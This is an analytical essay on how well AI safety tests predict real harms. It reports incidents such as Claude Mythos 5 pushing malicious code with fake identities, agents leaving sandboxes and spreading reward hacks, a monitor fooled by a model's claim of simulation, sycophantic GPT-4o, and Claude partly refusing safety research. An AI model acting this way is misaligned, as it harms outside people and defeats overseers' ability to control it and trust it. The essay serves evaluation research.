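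Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clear misuse.

This is fairly reassuring about biological weapons. But Anthropic had asked Sonnet 5 to look only for harmful biology, so the review provides no evidence about whether anyone used the same platforms for fraud or malware.

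Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The February report described the classifiers in detail but did not discuss the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic was already sending identical test prompts to several platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each, but these tests did not reveal the gap either.

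In a separate incident, a few contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, through a route with no biology classifiers running. Anthropic ended this within 90 minutes of learning of it. Cutting off access stopped every possible misuse, including the one kind that the biology classifiers would have stopped. The failure of access control had left all of those misuses possible. thezvi thinks biological weapons were an unlikely purpose and would worry much more about distillation.

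### What blocking costs researchers and defenders

An AI safeguard can get in the way of other aims, including safety, just as mowing sagebrush to help grouse drove out other birds. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that dangerous and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the high blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

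Anthropic launched Fable 5 with very broad biology classifiers to avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months. In August it narrowed them, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday health and educational questions, and Anthropic still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It checked that the new classifiers still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't say how many they missed.

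The cyber classifiers can also hinder people who defend against cyberattacks. They aim to block penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. A hospital's security tester might therefore get less help from Fable 5 and miss a flaw that an attacker using another tool could exploit. The classifiers could still do more good than harm, but judging that requires weighing the attacks they block against the defensive work they hinder.

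Safeguards that each cover one subject are easier to lift for people with a legitimate need. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers Mythos 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. If a single classifier had covered all dangerous subjects, exempting a vaccine researcher would also have unlocked help with hacking.

A model's refusals can obstruct safety research too. In an example thezvi takes from the August report, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave, so that the company could study them. Claude partly refused, improving existing methods but not inventing new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later. Anthropic found this troubling, while thezvi thought some reluctance was reasonable because the same techniques could do harm.

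### Predicting which safeguards carry over

A safeguard built for one harm should help against another only if the other harm also depends on the step the safeguard blocks. Fraudsters usually need an account but don't need a stolen model, so closing accounts should help against fraud and securing model weights should not. Neither fraud nor hacking requires help with growing a virus, so a biology classifier should do little against either. When two harms share a step, the safeguard must also be strong enough to stop the most capable person likely to attempt that step, and it must be running wherever they can attempt it.

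These predictions are largely untested. The published figures for the cyber classifiers come from hacking tests, and the bug bounty results come from biology questions. Anthropic could test its biology classifiers more broadly, and fairly easily, by running them on harmful requests about other subjects and counting how many they block. Weight security would be much harder to test, because a thief who gives up leaves no record of what they wanted the model for.

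## AI harms of 2025 and 2026 compared with what had been tested

Real harms and near misses are a more independent check on a list of threat scenarios than tests whose questions a company chooses, such as Anthropic's tests of its biology classifiers, because no company chooses what goes wrong once its models are in use. The table compares seven events with the headline scenarios of the time and with earlier tests. The second row describes allegations in lawsuits, and the last describes experiments.

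| Event | Headline scenario that covered it | Earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | None for sycophancy |
| Delusions, bad medical advice, suicide and violence alleged in suits over ChatGPT, 2026 | None | Answers about suicide and health, but not emotional reliance until late 2025 |
| Russian and Iranian influence campaigns using ChatGPT, reported October 2026 | Manipulation, listed by Google DeepMind and the EU but no longer by OpenAI | Not known |
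| Claude Mythos 5's actions against a real software project, July 2026 | Loss of control, in part | Milder forms of the behaviour |
| Claude's unintended actions on real websites, reported October 2026 | Loss of control, in part | Related behaviour in other Claude models |
| An AI agent's published attack on a software maintainer | Loss of control, in part | Blackmail in fictional scenarios |
| Cheating that spreads between agents, November 2026 | None | Few, because most tests run one agent alone |

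### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

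OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company had tested. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, and it tested potentially frontier models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

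The tests OpenAI did run looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, but this trial could hardly have caught the model's flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. A few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

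Nobody would expect a list of catastrophes to include flattery. But OpenAI was wrong to take good results on other tests as evidence that the model was safe to release when no test had checked for flattery. It has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking launches over personality or reliability problems, even when it can't measure them precisely.

### Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users

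Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

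If the allegations are true, these harms would still fall outside OpenAI's tracked categories, because they would build up one user at a time.

In spring 2025, OpenAI was already checking answers about suicide, so it had a test for part of what the states allege. But a test of single answers may miss what happens over weeks of conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. In October 2025, six months after the GPT-4o update, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*).

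Even a well-designed test can miss a harm that affects a very small share of users. Suppose a chatbot draws one user in 100,000 into a delusion each week. With 500 million users, that is 5,000 people a week. An evaluator who simulated 1,000 users for a week would have a 99% chance of seeing no cases.

### Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles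 under those names in about a dozen outlets.

OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, but continuing to track it might not have revealed the risk of these campaigns. Persuasion tests usually measure whether people change their minds after reading a model's text, while these campaigns relied more on false identities and on getting material published. A model could score low on persuasion and still be good enough to forge a memo. The Iranian operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which are closer to what persuasion tests measure, but those comments appeared to draw little attention.

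OpenAI caught both campaigns by investigating misuse, as it had planned to do when it dropped the category. But investigators usually find a campaign only after it has begun, and in the Iranian case dozens of articles had already appeared.

### Claude's actions against real people and websites

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can hack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which seven models tried to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

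In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the model to infer wrongly that there was no permitted solution, although it misbehaved in some runs where there was one.

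AISI had already tested for related behaviour. It had checked earlier Claude models, including Mythos Preview, for sabotage of safety research. On 22 July, six days before AISI discovered the incident, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in another AISI study had cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it. So AISI knew that models cheat in such exercises, but it had not anticipated that one would deceive strangers to do so.

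The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations.

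Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Filling in a form requires no dangerous capability, so no capability threshold would have caught this.

Earlier tests came closer to covering another event. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. Researchers had already been testing whether models would resort to blackmail, a similar kind of coercion, in fictional scenarios.

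### How Anthropic's misalignment rating changed

In February Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had mistakenly given the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low". Seven weeks later Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report, where it calls this category misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

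Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, which it had missed in its first search. It happened in January 2026, so when Anthropic published its February rating, a Claude model had already attacked a real target without the company noticing.

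Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed only milder forms of misalignment, and in April the company reported that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. But Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and seemed partly simulated and partly real. It learned by accident how far its models would go to finish a task, while measuring how well they could hack.

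It has since built tests that imitate the incidents. One is a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Another gives the model ordinary coding work that it can finish only by probing the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding work |
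|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The same company wrote both tests in response to the same kind of incident, yet the correlation between the two columns is only 0.22, so one test accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Without Mythos 5, the correlation is −0.26. Eight models are too few to measure a correlation well, and Anthropic cautions against reading much into their exact order. But someone who ran only the hacking exercise would have ranked Mythos 5.1 among the worst of the eight, though it did best on the coding test.

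AISI also based a pre-release test on the incident. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

These new tests are entirely simulated, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

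A model may also claim that nothing is real as an excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

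### Cheating that spreads between agents

Nearly all these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop the others, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

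An accurate test of a single agent can therefore still give the wrong impression of a group. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, and a company puts 100 of them on a team where everyone sees everyone's work. The chance that at least one cheats is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 94% of the others then copy it, about 60% of the agents will cheat on average, even though 1% was the correct rate for an agent tested alone.

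Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the group had solved 37 of them when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. According to the technology site tbreak, about a quarter of the agents warned their peers and filed complaints but had no means of stopping the cheating.

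Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. METR (2026) investigated a case in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate through a message board, and 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher decides which agents see the cheat.

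The UK test had a small element of coordination between agents too. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic had seen no coordination in its own four incidents. Public benchmarks gave little warning of this, since the six that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions about collusion.

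### Incident databases as a check on tests

These seven events are a small sample, and they are the most widely reported ones. A fairer check would take hundreds of entries from an incident database and record whether the developer had tested the model for each harm before release. No published study appears to do this.

The databases count different things. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the whole UK test in a single entry, including all 19 actions and both companies' models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is about the publication of the August risk report. A researcher who only counted entries would give a company's warning about its models the same weight as an attack by one of them.

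It is even harder to establish what each developer had tested, because developers rarely publish what they did not test. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is useful because it includes this information, but OpenAI wrote it only after the update had gone wrong.

### Objections to judging tests by events

Developers can reply that frequent harms reveal little about rare catastrophes. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is 99.8% if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and still 81% if it is 1 in 10. Two years without one are therefore very weak evidence about which estimate is right, and not a reason for developers to stop testing for biological weapons.

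But this reply also undermines the indicator claim, because if everyday harms and catastrophes are so loosely related, low results on tests for catastrophes are no reason to expect few everyday harms.

Headline harms may also be absent because safeguards work. The July incidents are some evidence for this, since they happened with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic later ran the records of its three main incidents through Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which flagged more than 40% of the turns in each. A single flag would have ended the session. Anthropic built these classifiers to stop customers from hacking other people, so this is rare direct evidence that a safeguard against one threat can also protect against another, in this case a model that starts hacking real targets by itself.

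A different monitor, meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

The case that safeguards explain why so little misuse has been recorded is weaker for biological weapons. Anthropic found no clear misuse on the contractor platforms that had run without its filters. Contractors are not typical users, so the filters may prevent more misuse elsewhere, or few people may have tried to use AI for this purpose.

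Uneven reporting is the most serious problem. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept looking, and it then searched about 481 million records for others. A company that never searches has no incidents to report, so a list of known events makes the more open developers look worse. Readers can't use the events to rank companies or to estimate how common any harm is.

These cases can still show that a gap in testing exists, since one case is enough for that. They also show what kind of gap it is, and so what might have helped. A test for sycophancy would have been fairly easy to write in early 2025. Evaluators could test for cheating that spreads between agents by running existing tests on groups of them. Testing for the behavior in the Mythos 5 incident would have required an exercise with no permitted solution, which Anthropic had not thought to include. A better test of the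 model might have made no difference to the influence campaigns, and the money would probably be better spent on investigators.

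## How to choose and check a set of threat scenarios

Most of the testing gaps behind the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were discovered only after something had gone wrong. Evaluators could find such gaps earlier with a good method for choosing scenarios and a way to check the choice. Conservation planners have made some progress on both. Ward, Rhodes and colleagues (2019), in *Use of surrogate species to cost-effectively prioritize conservation actions*, estimated that Australia could help almost eight times as many threatened species for the same money by choosing its priority species differently.

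### Choosing species by threat and cost

The Australian government prioritized 73 threatened species because it thought they were important umbrella species. Ward and colleagues estimated that managing every threat to all 73 would cost 550 million Australian dollars a year and benefit 103 species, about 6% of the country's threatened land species. They calculated another list that would benefit 816 species, or 46%, on the same budget.

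The researchers calculated each species' value as an umbrella from maps of where species live and a government database of the threats they face. Suppose 40% of a wallaby's range lies within a bandicoot's, and the wallaby faces four threats, of which only foxes also threaten the bandicoot. Managing the bandicoot's threats then counts as a tenth of the full benefit to the wallaby (0.4 × ¼). Comparing range maps alone would give 0.4, even if foxes were the wallaby's least serious threat.

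Ward and colleagues took the costs from 15 published studies and assumed that doubling the managed area raises the total cost by only about 23%. A computer then picked the species with the most benefit per dollar, removed the threats that managing it would address, and recalculated the benefits of the remaining species. It repeated these steps until the money ran out.

The Australasian bittern, a wetland bird, ranked as the best umbrella species. Managing the threats to it would cost about 2.3 million dollars a year and benefit 15 other species. Managing the threats to the koala would cost twice as much and benefit ten others, yet the koala was not on the government's list. The new list kept 43 of the government's 73 species.

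Choosing better umbrella species explains only part of the improvement. Of the 816 species, 608 help no others and are on the list because they are cheap to save. The other 208 are still about twice as many as the government's list would benefit, and they would use only part of the budget. Similarly, an AI developer may learn more from running many cheap tests, each for one danger, than from searching for a few scenarios that represent all the others.

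All these figures come from a model, not from counting animals. Ward and colleagues assumed that removing a quarter of a species' threats gives a quarter of the benefit, but if the wallaby needs relief from all four threats to survive, removing only the foxes achieves nothing. They also used a computer to find a new list that did well on the same measure they used to compare the two lists, which gave it an advantage over the government's. A fairer test would use data that weren't used to choose the list.

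### Testing indicator species on hidden samples

*Model-based indicators for co-clustered environments and species communities* includes a test of this kind, using 834 samples of insects and other arthropods from traps across Canada. A statistical model sorted more than 11,000 species into overlapping groups whose members tend to occur together, then scored how well each species indicates each group. A good indicator is found reliably where its group lives and rarely anywhere else.

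The researchers hid a tenth of the samples at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted which species were in the hidden ones. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model could tell a case where a species was present from one where it was absent, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table shows the results with ten groups.

| Information used to predict the other species | Accuracy |
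|---|---|
| Habitat only | 0.716 |
| Habitat and 5 indicator species per group | 0.729 |
| Habitat and 15 indicator species per group | 0.814 |

Fifty indicator species added almost nothing to a free land cover map, while 150 made a useful difference. The AI equivalent of that map is a general capability score, which developers already have. An evaluation suite is worth running as an indicator only if it predicts untested dangers better than that score does.

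In the hidden samples, species that live in several kinds of habitat were also the hardest to predict, because the scoring favours specialists as indicators. For these species, a set restricted to large insects, or to moths, butterflies and beetles, often did better than the top-scoring set. The model also scores each species separately, so it can choose several indicators that carry the same information. The paper identifies scoring whole sets as the most pressing improvement.

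### Choosing scenarios for what they add

Ecologists avoid this kind of repetition by picking each new indicator for what it adds to the rest, a method called complementarity. Suppose a developer has time to test two of the four scenarios below. Each covers one or more risk pathways, which here means things a model might do on the way to causing harm.

| Scenario | Pathways covered |
|---|---|
| A: a romance scam | a (opening fake accounts), b (writing persuasive messages), c (moving stolen money) |
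| B: a phishing attack on a company | a, b, d (exploiting a software flaw) |
| C: an agent that oversteps its instructions and conceals it | e (acting without permission), f (hiding its actions) |
| D: a break-in to a server | d |

Scenarios A and B each cover three of the six pathways, but they share two, so together they cover only four. C covers fewer pathways than B, but it repeats none of A's.

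| Pair | Pathways covered | Surrogacy score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0 |
| A and C | 5 | 1 |
| A and D | 4 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 1 |
| B and D | 3 | −1 |
| C and D | 3 | −1 |

The average over all six pairs is four, so the developer who picks the two largest scenarios does no better than one who picks two at random. A and C cover five, the most of any pair.

Starting with the scenario that covers the most pathways, then adding whichever one covers the most new pathways, is quick but doesn't always find the best set. Suppose we can choose two scenarios, and X covers pathways 1 to 4, Y covers 1, 2 and 5, and Z covers 3, 4 and 6. This method picks X first and ends with five pathways, although Y and Z together cover all six. With 30 candidate scenarios there are only 142,506 possible sets of five, so a computer can check them all.

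The published safety tests HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in much the same order, so a developer who has run HarmBench would learn more from a test of truthfulness than from SORRY-Bench.

The table of pathways is the method's weak point because it depends on someone's judgment about which pathway each scenario represents. For example, evaluators might use a romance scam to represent persuasive messages, but a model that writes poor romantic messages may still write convincing fake invoices. To check whether a scenario represents a pathway, evaluators need results from tests outside the suite.

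### A check for an evaluation suite

Evaluators could check a suite in much the same way as the Canadian indicators, by using it to predict results they haven't seen. No developer appears to have published such a check for a whole suite.

Before running any tests, evaluators should write down the target set, meaning the threats that the suite is supposed to represent. Otherwise they could quietly drop the scenarios that the suite failed to predict. The target set might combine a public list such as the MIT AI Risk Repository with reported incidents and threats suggested by specialists, with duplicates merged and any exclusions stated.

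The evaluators would then draw scenarios from the target set at random and build a test for each. Drawing at random lets them generalize to the scenarios they didn't draw. Suppose they draw 60, and the suite correctly predicts that the model is safe in all of them. If the model were unsafe in 5% of the scenarios on the list despite a prediction that it was safe, the chance of drawing 60 without finding such a case would be about 5% (0.95⁶⁰). The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that such cases make up less than one in 20 of the scenarios. With ten scenarios, the chance would be 60%, so ten good results would be weak evidence. Sixty hand-picked scenarios would not support this conclusion, however alarming they sounded.

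Neither the people who build the suite nor the people who train the model should see the held-out scenarios. The evaluators run the suite, write down what they expect in each held-out scenario, and only then run the held-out tests.

The evaluators need a random baseline, because even if the headline suite predicts well, another suite might have predicted just as well. Here the baseline is a set of suites of the same cost, drawn at random from a pool of other tests. Suppose the average prediction error is 11 points for the headline suite, 12 for the random suites and 7 for the best suite a computer can find. The surrogacy score, with errors in place of numbers of species, is then (11 − 12) / (7 − 12), or 0.2. If predictions from general capability alone are also off by 11 points, the evaluators have learned nothing new about the held-out dangers from the headline suite.

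Evaluators should also weight each error by the harm at stake. Suppose the suite is right about nine held-out scenarios that average 100 expected deaths a year each, and wrong about a tenth that averages 10,000. It is right 90% of the time, but the scenarios it got right account for only 8% of the expected deaths. Estimates of severity can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so evaluators should publish both figures. They should also report false alarms, which waste some testing time, separately from missed dangers.

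For the next generation of models, evaluators would draw new held-out scenarios and repeat the check. In the most demanding version of the check, they would predict the new models' results using only what they learned from older models. This avoids mistaking a shared trend over time for a real link between two dangers.

Apollo Research estimates that one good suite takes several months to build, so 60 good held-out tests may be more than any single company could produce. Rougher tests would take less work. They would make the predictions look worse than they are, but they would do the same to the random suites, so the comparison could still be informative.

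### Methods that already do part of this

For the target set, evaluators could borrow the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers trace how parts of a system could fail and combine the probabilities. An AI model doesn't divide into parts like that, so the adapted method starts from a taxonomy of what a system can do, what specialist knowledge, tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect.

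Assessors go through the taxonomy one item at a time. For cybersecurity knowledge, for example, they ask what harm would become possible if an AI system had as much of it as it plausibly could and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from dangerous capabilities as well as from poor performance on useful tasks. They then rate the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, because the evidence rarely supports a precise probability.

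Wisakanto and colleagues put breadth before depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that nobody can list every way an AI system could cause harm, and they describe their method as sampling. But the assessors look for the most critical hazards instead of choosing them at random, so the results are useful for deciding what to worry about but don't support the kind of conclusion that 60 random scenarios would.

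Google DeepMind started instead from what attackers actually do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and reduced them to seven typical patterns, including phishing and ransomware. They favoured patterns that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. For each pattern, they looked for the steps that required the most time, money or skill, and tested whether a model could reduce those requirements.

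Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, which has to change as people's shopping does. Their 50 test challenges were not public, so a model was unlikely to have seen them in training. In early 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and included much less on how attackers gather information about a target, avoid detection and keep their access. That finding may have stayed current longer than the score.

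A set of past attacks can represent only what people have already tried, but it would be fairly easy to check. Google could count how many of the following year's attacks fit the seven patterns. If few did, people would know before relying on the set again that it was out of date.

The AI safety organisation SaferAI tried to cover attacks that have not happened as well as those that have. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combined types of attacker, target and attack method to get 560 possible cyberattack scenarios. They dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, favoured those that had been common in the past, and added some that AI might make possible. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine scenarios. It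 warns against using its figures directly for decisions without further validation.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection leans towards familiar attacks. It could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. They considered this acceptable because they were looking only 12 months ahead and expected unfamiliar attacks to be a small part of the risk.

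For simplicity, their calculations also leave out unlisted routes to success. If an attacker has two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, at least one works 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). A third, unlisted route of the same kind would raise this to 27%, but the calculation would still give 19%.

As a check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The expert could evidently recognise wrong numbers, but noticing that a whole scenario is missing is a different skill. Estimating a random 20 of the 560 combinations would be a more direct test of whether the nine scenarios represent the rest. These estimates would have to be rough, because a full set of estimates for one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

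Automated audits can produce many scenarios with less effort. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes programs that rewrite harmful prompts, as well as work by Perez and others, who had language models write the tests and found new kinds of failure.

A large number of generated scenarios can be misleading, because versions of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a program writes 100 versions of each of ten ideas, and the results for versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 scenarios then contain about as much information as 20 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5)). For the check described above, such programs would be more useful for turning randomly drawn scenarios into working tests than for choosing which scenarios to draw.

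### Attackers who choose untested paths

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It notes that most current risk models describe one likely attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers change tactics during an attack and from month to month.

Attackers can avoid the scenarios that a developer is known to test, but not held-out scenarios that are chosen at random and kept secret. The held-out check still estimates only the share of listed paths that are open, and an attacker needs just one open path. If fewer than one in 20 of 1,000 listed paths are open, there could still be almost 50 ways to cause harm. For deliberate misuse, evaluators should therefore give more weight to the worst held-out result than to the average. They should also test the steps that many paths share, such as getting an account.

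The check can show that a suite has missed a dangerous path and give a rough upper limit on how common such paths are, but it can't show that none are left.

### Tests that developers train towards

A developer can improve a model's scores on known tests without making it much safer. If the developer trains the model to refuse the kinds of request in the suite and little else, its scores no longer indicate how it will handle other dangers.

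Held-out scenarios can show whether training on a suite improved a model's safety in general or only on that suite. Suppose the share of safe responses rises from 70% to 95% on the suite after training, but only from 70% to 74% on held-out scenarios. Most of the improvement is specific to the suite. If the held-out share had risen to 93%, the training would have made the model safer in general, and using the suite for it would have been fine.

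This works only while the scenarios stay secret. Once a developer has seen the failures and fixed them, evaluators have to draw new scenarios, which adds to the cost. It would also be better for an outside body to keep the scenarios. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern from their workshop, that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit its models.

Keeping scenarios secret doesn't help if the model recognises tests in general, because an unpublished test can look as artificial as a published one. If such a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the suite will accurately predict the held-out results, but neither will match how the model behaves in use.

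### Risks that nobody has listed

The check can show that a suite is a poor guide to the listed risks, but a good result is no evidence about unlisted risks, because a random draw represents only the list it comes from. The workshop experts raised the same problem with risk models. If the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of what could happen, the total risk they give is a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for finding the main dangers and comparing safeguards, but much less suitable for showing that a model is safe. They add that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

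Ecologists don't have a complete list of species either, but their traps catch insects whether or not anyone has described them. About three quarters of the species in the Canadian traps had no scientific name. AI developers could similarly have reviewers look for any kind of harm in a random sample of real conversations and agent sessions, with protections for privacy. The reviewers could then count how many of the harms they found were missing from the target set.

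Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations showed that a model can do much of the reading. That review looked only for harmful biology, so a search for unlisted harms would need broader instructions. It would also need more human judgement, because reviewers would have to recognise a problem that nobody had described to them.

Such a sample would be best at finding everyday harms, such as a chatbot that flatters its users. A catastrophe is too rare to turn up in it, and reviewers can't see job losses or most other effects on society by reading conversations. For the rarest and largest risks, evaluators still have to rely on people imagining what could go wrong.

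### Models that change faster than forests

A developer can replace its best model within months, and a suite that predicted held-out dangers well for the old model may fail for the new one, perhaps because the new model can use tools that the old one could not. Murray and colleagues relied on benchmarks partly because experiments with human participants, though they can be more informative, produce results that apply to one model and soon become obsolete.

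Evaluators can run automated tests on a new model within days, so they can repeat the check far more often than an ecologist can resurvey a forest. But they don't have many models to learn from. If a suite's predictions held up for ten models in a row, the record would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a suite that fails for one model in four would still have about a 6% chance of such a run (0.75¹⁰). The evidence would be weaker still if most of the ten models came from the same company and shared much of their training.

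The workshop experts did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that important changes, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update. They also recommended recording the assumptions behind each estimate, so that people can see which ones new evidence has overturned. For an evaluation suite, this record should include the range of models on which the suite has been checked. If a new model is well above that range in general capability, evaluators should treat the suite as unchecked for that model and directly test more of the dangers it was supposed to represent.
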